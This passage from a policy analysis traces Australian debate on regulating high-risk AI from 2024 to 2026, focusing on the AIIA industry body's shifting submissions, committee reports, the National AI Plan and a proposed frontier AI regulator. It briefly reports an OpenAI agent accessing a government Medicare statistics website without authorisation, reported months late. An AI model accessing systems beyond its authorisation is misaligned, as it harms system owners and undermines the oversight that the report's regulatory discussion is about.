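The AIIA asked for "global interoperability in conformity assessments". It wanted Australia's process to align with those of the EU and Canada, with ISO/IEC 42001 and with the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. But it did not expressly ask Australia to accept a foreign assessment in place of its own, so a company with EU certification might still need a second assessment in Australia, even if the two were nearly identical. The AIIA's opposition to the EU Act was selective, since it was willing to align with the EU on assessment procedures.

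The AIIA opposed compulsory third-party audits, arguing that AI auditors had no agreed professional standards and no governing body. It proposed that companies with the capacity demonstrate compliance through "robust internal processes" instead. The government had already suggested that developers, third parties or regulators could carry out the assessments. In May, though, the AIIA had recommended that businesses audit their algorithms routinely and involve "independent external auditors". That advice was voluntary, not a legal condition of sale, but if there are too few competent auditors for a compulsory scheme, companies that follow the advice will also have trouble finding good ones.

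The AIIA also resisted disclosure of training data, which it regarded as commercially confidential. It argued that testing a model's outputs is a better way to judge how the model will perform in a particular use. Output tests can show that a system treats women worse than men, but information about the data may be necessary to find out why.

#### A narrow Option 2

The AIIA rejected Option 3 as heavy-handed and likely to override existing laws, and it used the EU Act as its main example. The government had modelled Option 3 more closely on Canada's bill, which would exempt sectors with equivalent rules. The AIIA did not address those exemptions.

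The AIIA preferred Option 2, provided the law stayed narrow and left the detail to standards. But it wanted the framework to be based on principles and outcomes "rather than explicit legislation", although Option 2 was a proposal for legislation. It also asked the government to "enact an effective regulatory body or mechanism". A new regulator would fit Option 3 better, because Option 2 relied on existing ones. The Human Technology Institute thought either option could work with careful drafting.

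### Software that screens job applicants

Suppose an employer uses software to score every CV it receives, and automatically rejects the lowest-scoring half. The four approaches would treat it as follows:

| Approach | Is it high-risk? | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| EU list | Yes. The list covers software that filters applications or evaluates candidates | Little in this case. There are exemptions for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but not for systems that profile individuals |
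| AIIA, May | Yes. Recruitment is one of its two examples | Whether minor tools, such as interview schedulers, would also count |
| Government principles, September | Yes. The department said so of automated CV scanning that determines a person's suitability | Whether the answer changes if the software only ranks applicants and a person decides |
| AIIA, October | Probably not. It is not among the four uses, and rejection is rarely an imminent threat to health or safety | Whether discrimination could qualify it as a clear risk to human rights |

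The department based its answer on two reasons, that the software could affect people's access to work and that it could discriminate against certain groups. Neither reason depends on imminent physical danger. The AIIA could reply that anti-discrimination law already applies, or that a later review could add recruitment to the list. In October it made neither argument about recruitment, and it did not explain why it had left out an example it had put forward itself less than five months earlier.

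### Added detail or a change of position?

Much of the October submission develops what the AIIA had already said. It had opposed an EU-style law in May and asked for a narrow scope and international standards. Its support for Option 2 is compatible with all of these positions. Its September call for speed also had a precedent in June, when it described a "prompt and balanced" framework as something it had long wanted. It is not unusual for an industry body to welcome a proposal on the day of its release and criticise the drafting later, once its members have had time to study it.

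Three changes are harder to explain in this way. The AIIA praised the definition as clear and later called it too ambiguous, although the government had not changed it. It dropped recruitment from its examples. After urging the government to enact the guardrails as quickly as possible, it warned against "a rush into legislation without proper implementation and learning". It now wanted the department to map the supply chain and simulate the effect of its proposals. It also wanted industry to try out AI systems in a regulatory "sandbox", a controlled setting with lighter rules.

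The AIIA did not propose passing a very small law at once and adding duties later, which might have reconciled speed with caution. Option 2, a framework law, was poorly suited to quick action. The government had warned that it would take time to have effect because several agencies would have to agree to amend their own laws at about the same time.

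## What became of the guardrails and the AIIA's requests, November 2024 to December 2026

The mandatory guardrails never became law. A Senate committee endorsed a strong version of them in November 2024, but a year later the government set them aside and relied on existing laws. In November 2026, after an AI agent breached a government website, the prime minister again proposed binding rules, but for a much smaller group of companies.

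### The Senate committee's final report

The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, which had received the AIIA's submission in May, published its final report in November 2024. The first of its 13 recommendations called for dedicated legislation on high-risk AI across the whole economy. This was Option 3 in the government's proposals paper, and the AIIA had rejected that option the month before.

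The committee wanted to define "high-risk" through principles and a list of uses, as the AIIA had proposed. Unlike the AIIA, it wanted a non-exhaustive list that explicitly included general-purpose models. It also wanted the definition to cover AI that affects people's rights at work, which would probably include software that screens job applicants.

The committee was sceptical of some of the evidence it heard from industry. It cited the Tech Council on the importance of transparency, then found that several large companies lacked it. According to the Parliament of Australia, senators asked Amazon, Google and Meta whether they trained their models on data from users of their other services, and received "largely opaque" answers. When asked which of 28 listed products had supplied user data, Google only repeated that it trained on publicly available data. Meta confirmed that it used public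 Facebook and Instagram posts dating back to 2007, but did not answer questions about private messages on Messenger and WhatsApp. Amazon said it did not disclose specific sources of training data.

These answers weaken the AIIA's October case for keeping training data confidential, though they do not show that the companies misused anyone's data. The AIIA's alternative was to test a model's outputs, which rarely reveals whose personal information went into the model. If a parliamentary inquiry cannot find out, an ordinary customer is unlikely to. The committee also cited a Stanford University index that scored models on 100 indicators of transparency. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 49, Google's Gemini 47 and Amazon's Titan 41. Across all the models in the index, transparency was weakest on data.

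### The Productivity Commission's advice to pause

In the August 2025 interim report of its inquiry *Harnessing data and digital technology*, the Productivity Commission instead recommended that the government pause work on the mandatory guardrails until reviews of existing laws had identified the gaps. It estimated that AI could add about $116 billion to the Australian economy over a decade, and feared that poorly designed regulation would hold back adoption.

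The commission reasoned that many harms from AI, such as discrimination and unsafe products, are familiar and may already be covered by existing laws. Where a law proved inadequate, the commission wanted the government to look first for an amendment that would apply to any technology, and to make rules specific to AI only as a last resort.

This approach avoids duplication, but it postpones the preventive duties that the government had been considering since January 2024. The commission's advice partly resembled the AIIA's October 2024 request that the industry department simulate the effect of its proposals before legislating.

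### A new chief executive at the AIIA

Bush left the AIIA at the end of July 2025, shortly before the commission released its interim report. Brookes reported in *AIIA chief Simon Bush steps down* that Bush was leaving for another senior role in the IT industry, and recalled Bush's criticism of the federal government's lack of dedicated funding. Elizabeth Whitelock became interim chief executive, and the AIIA (2025) announced her permanent appointment on 15 December. The AIIA's positions after July 2025 are therefore not evidence of Bush's views.

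In October, the AIIA (2025) urged the government to act quickly on the report *Australia's AI Opportunities*. It described a "sliding doors" moment in the global race for AI capability and asked for practical measures to help Australian firms, particularly small and medium ones, adopt and export AI.

### The National AI Plan

The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. By then, Tim Ayres had replaced Husic as industry minister. The plan contained no mandatory guardrails. It instead took what White & Case's *Australia's National AI Plan* called a "two-pronged approach" of clarifying and strengthening existing laws and issuing more guidance.

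The government gave its reasons in the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*. It argued that existing laws were robust and mostly technology-neutral, and that regulators who already knew their sectors were best placed to find and deal with harms. It said this approach would let it respond quickly to specific problems, such as apps that create fake nude images. It also cited a Treasury review that found consumers had the same strong protections for AI products as for traditional ones. Companies would receive guidance on six voluntary practices for adopting AI responsibly. The government said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary.

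The Treasury finding supports the government's case on consumer law, but has little bearing on someone an algorithm rejects for a job or a loan. The government also did not explain why its 2024 conclusion about prevention no longer meant that guardrails were needed. Some of its other measures were preventive, however. For example, it had promised a "digital duty of care", which would require technology companies to make their products safer and have systems to prevent a range of online harms.

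The plan's main new institution was an AI Safety Institute, which would test advanced models, monitor harms and advise ministers and regulators. The Australian Government (2026) finally replied to the Senate committee in April, stating that the institute would receive $29.8 million over four years and "will not be a regulator". The government again described established laws as the foundation of its approach.

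#### Consultation and international alignment

The government also dropped its plan for a permanent expert body. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, linked that decision to a warning from Toby Walsh, a member of the temporary AI Expert Group, that young people risked being "sacrificed for the profits of big tech". The AI Safety Institute would consult unions, business and researchers, a weaker arrangement than a standing body with its own members and a duty to advise.

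The government wanted to bring domestic and foreign approaches closer together and "reduce regulatory friction", much as the AIIA had asked in January 2024. It listed cooperation with Singapore, the United Kingdom, South Korea and India, and a planned technology deal with the United States. White & Case thought Australia still needed to do more to align with its neighbours on safety thresholds, the use of data in training and cross-border data transfers. Without an AI Act, companies avoid a separate set of Australian duties, but exporters don't get a domestic certificate that a foreign regulator might accept.

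#### Reactions to the plan

DIGI, an industry association whose members include Google, Meta and TikTok, welcomed the plan because it made the government's approach clear. The Greens senator David Shoebridge accused the government of "abandoning AI guardrails under the guise of a delay", according to Cyber Daily's *Reactions to Labor's National AI Plan mixed*. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, wanted a law modelled on the EU AI Act and compared the plan to Australia's "light touch" privacy principles of 2000, which it considered a failure.

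Digital Rights Watch's *Media Release* (2025) was slightly more favourable. It approved of the proposals for stronger regulators, privacy reform and a say for workers, but called them aspirations rather than commitments. In expert comments collected by Scimex (2025), Dr Akhtar warned that AI monitoring could erode workers' rights and that guidance and investment would not be enough to prevent it.

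The critics were right that a company could ignore the guidance without penalty. The comparison with privacy law is less conclusive, because weak rules in one field do not prove that existing laws will fail in another. The better objection is that relying on many regulators works only if each has the powers and staff to deal with AI, and the plan postponed most of the work of providing them.

The AIIA has made no known statement on the plan, the regulator proposed in November 2026, or the report of that year's parliamentary joint committee.

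### What the AIIA asked of state governments

The AIIA published detailed positions on high-risk AI in 2026, in submissions to two states. Both submissions were mainly about how governments should use AI themselves, so they are only indirect evidence of what the AIIA wanted from national law.

The AIIA's 2026 paper *An Artificial Intelligence (AI) strategy for the South Australian government* proposed classifying systems by the impact of their decisions, the sensitivity of their data and their potential for harm. High-risk systems would need testing before deployment, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. The AIIA also wanted compulsory bias audits, human involvement in high-impact decisions and a register of government AI systems, public where appropriate.

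This is a much broader idea of risk than the "clear and imminent threat of harm" that the AIIA had proposed to the federal government in October 2024. The AIIA also wanted compulsory documentation of training data, which it had previously resisted disclosing. The two positions may be consistent, because a government buying software can write such conditions into a contract and keep the answers confidential, while a law would impose them on every company it covered. Governments also make decisions about people who cannot choose another provider.

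In June, the AIIA's *Recommendations on the Queensland Government Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) cited Robodebt, a federal scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients through automated calculations, and a strong example of risk that isn't physical. The AIIA said the lessons applied directly to AI in child protection, health triage and compliance. It asked for an ethics advisory body to review high-risk systems before deployment, and for agencies to be able to withdraw a system quickly. It also wanted a new government AI centre to speed up adoption without "adding approval layers", but the ethics body's review would be such a layer unless agencies were free to ignore it.

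The Queensland submission also covered AI agents, which can carry out a series of actions with little human involvement. The AIIA wanted different rules for different levels of autonomy, and compulsory audit trails. It considered agents built into established business platforms less risky than standalone ones, because they inherit the platform's access controls and records. The argument is reasonable, but an agent with legitimate access can still do damage. The argument also suits AIIA members that sell such platforms.

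The AIIA was more specific about consultation than it had been in January 2024. It asked South Australia for regular industry forums, joint pilots and a standing advisory group that would include academics and community representatives as well as industry. It also wanted the state's rules to align with national and international principles for responsible AI. It described Queensland's policy, which was aligned with ISO 38507, the international standard on the governance of AI, as part of a sound foundation.

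### The Medicare breach and the change in federal policy

Federal policy began to change before the government knew about the breach. In early July 2026, according to the law firm Maddocks, the assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, distinguished everyday harms, such as those from automated decisions, from "frontier" risks, such as AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. On 15 July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a set of Australian Standards for AI. Most of the detail in his *AI in Australia's interests* concerned the electricity and water that large data centres use. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would draft the standards, and Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* forecast legislation in early 2027.

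A week later, the government outlined its priorities for everyday harms, which included consumer protection, a digital duty of care, privacy, workplace safety and a framework for automated decision-making (Carolino, 2026).

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent accessed the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with data on Australia's universal healthcare system, without authorisation. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. It apologised for the breach and its slow response. The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law.

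That uncertainty was a problem for a policy that relied on existing laws. A company had taken about three months to report an intrusion into a government system, and the government could not readily say what offence, if any, had occurred. The government commissioned a rapid review, whose 18 recommendations included considering compulsory reporting of cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour (actions that conflict with the developer's intentions), and criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation.

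### The proposed AI safety regulator

On 10 November 2026 Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations and announced a regulator for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), the companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents. The regulator could impose significant penalties, but the government had not yet given amounts. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments and continuing disclosure of companies' safety frameworks.

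The ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation* said these protections would be part of the AI Standards legislation. If the July timetable still holds, a bill would reach Parliament in early 2027.

Albanese called Australia "the first mover", and it may be one of the first countries to plan a regulator specifically for frontier AI, but the EU and California already have similar duties in law. Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, secure them and report serious incidents. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The overlap could help with international alignment, provided the Australian regulator accepts evaluations companies have already done for other authorities.

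The proposal fits less well with the AIIA's 2024 opposition to compulsory third-party audits. Evaluating a model's abilities differs somewhat from auditing a company's compliance, but both depend on finding enough competent people to do them.

#### The joint committee's report

Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) noted in *From patchwork to playbook* that both Houses of Parliament had set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August. By 24 November it had published its final report, with more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported that the committee supported an AI safety regulator and wanted a parliamentary committee to monitor the technology. The Joint Select Committee also recommended paying Australian creators when companies train models on their work, and consulting workers before an employer introduces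 AI tools.

In Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*, several technology executives called the recommendations a solid start, provided the government acted on them. None of the recommendations has become law.

### Frontier companies or high-risk settings?

In 2024 the government asked mainly what an organisation was using AI for. The November 2026 proposal asks how advanced a company's models are.

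| | Guardrails proposed in September 2024 | Regulator proposed in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What brings duties | Uses with serious possible effects, and all general-purpose models | Models at the cutting edge of current capability |
| Who has duties | Developers and deployers | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Main duties | Ten guardrails, including testing, human oversight and ways to challenge decisions | Independent evaluation, security controls, risk management and incident reporting |
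| Who enforces them | Existing regulators or a new one, depending on the legal option | A new regulator |
| An employer's CV-screening software | High-risk if it determines whether a person is suitable | The employer has no new duties, but the developer of an underlying frontier model might |

The new proposal most resembles the part of the 2024 scheme that dealt with general-purpose models, particularly the alternative of setting a threshold for technical capability. The government defines frontier AI only as the most sophisticated models of the day, so it still has to decide how to measure sophistication. In 2024 the AIIA objected to using computing power as the measure.

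A narrow law would apply to a few large companies, including some that Australian regulators might otherwise struggle to reach, and would spare most small firms the work of classifying their own products. It would also address the Medicare breach more directly than the 2024 guardrails, whose ten main duties did not include promptly reporting incidents to the government.

But many of the harms that worried people in 2024 do not require a frontier model. A fairly simple program can reject job applicants unfairly or miscalculate a welfare debt, as Robodebt did. Under the 2026 approach, protection against those harms depends on the separate reforms to privacy, workplace safety and automated decision-making.
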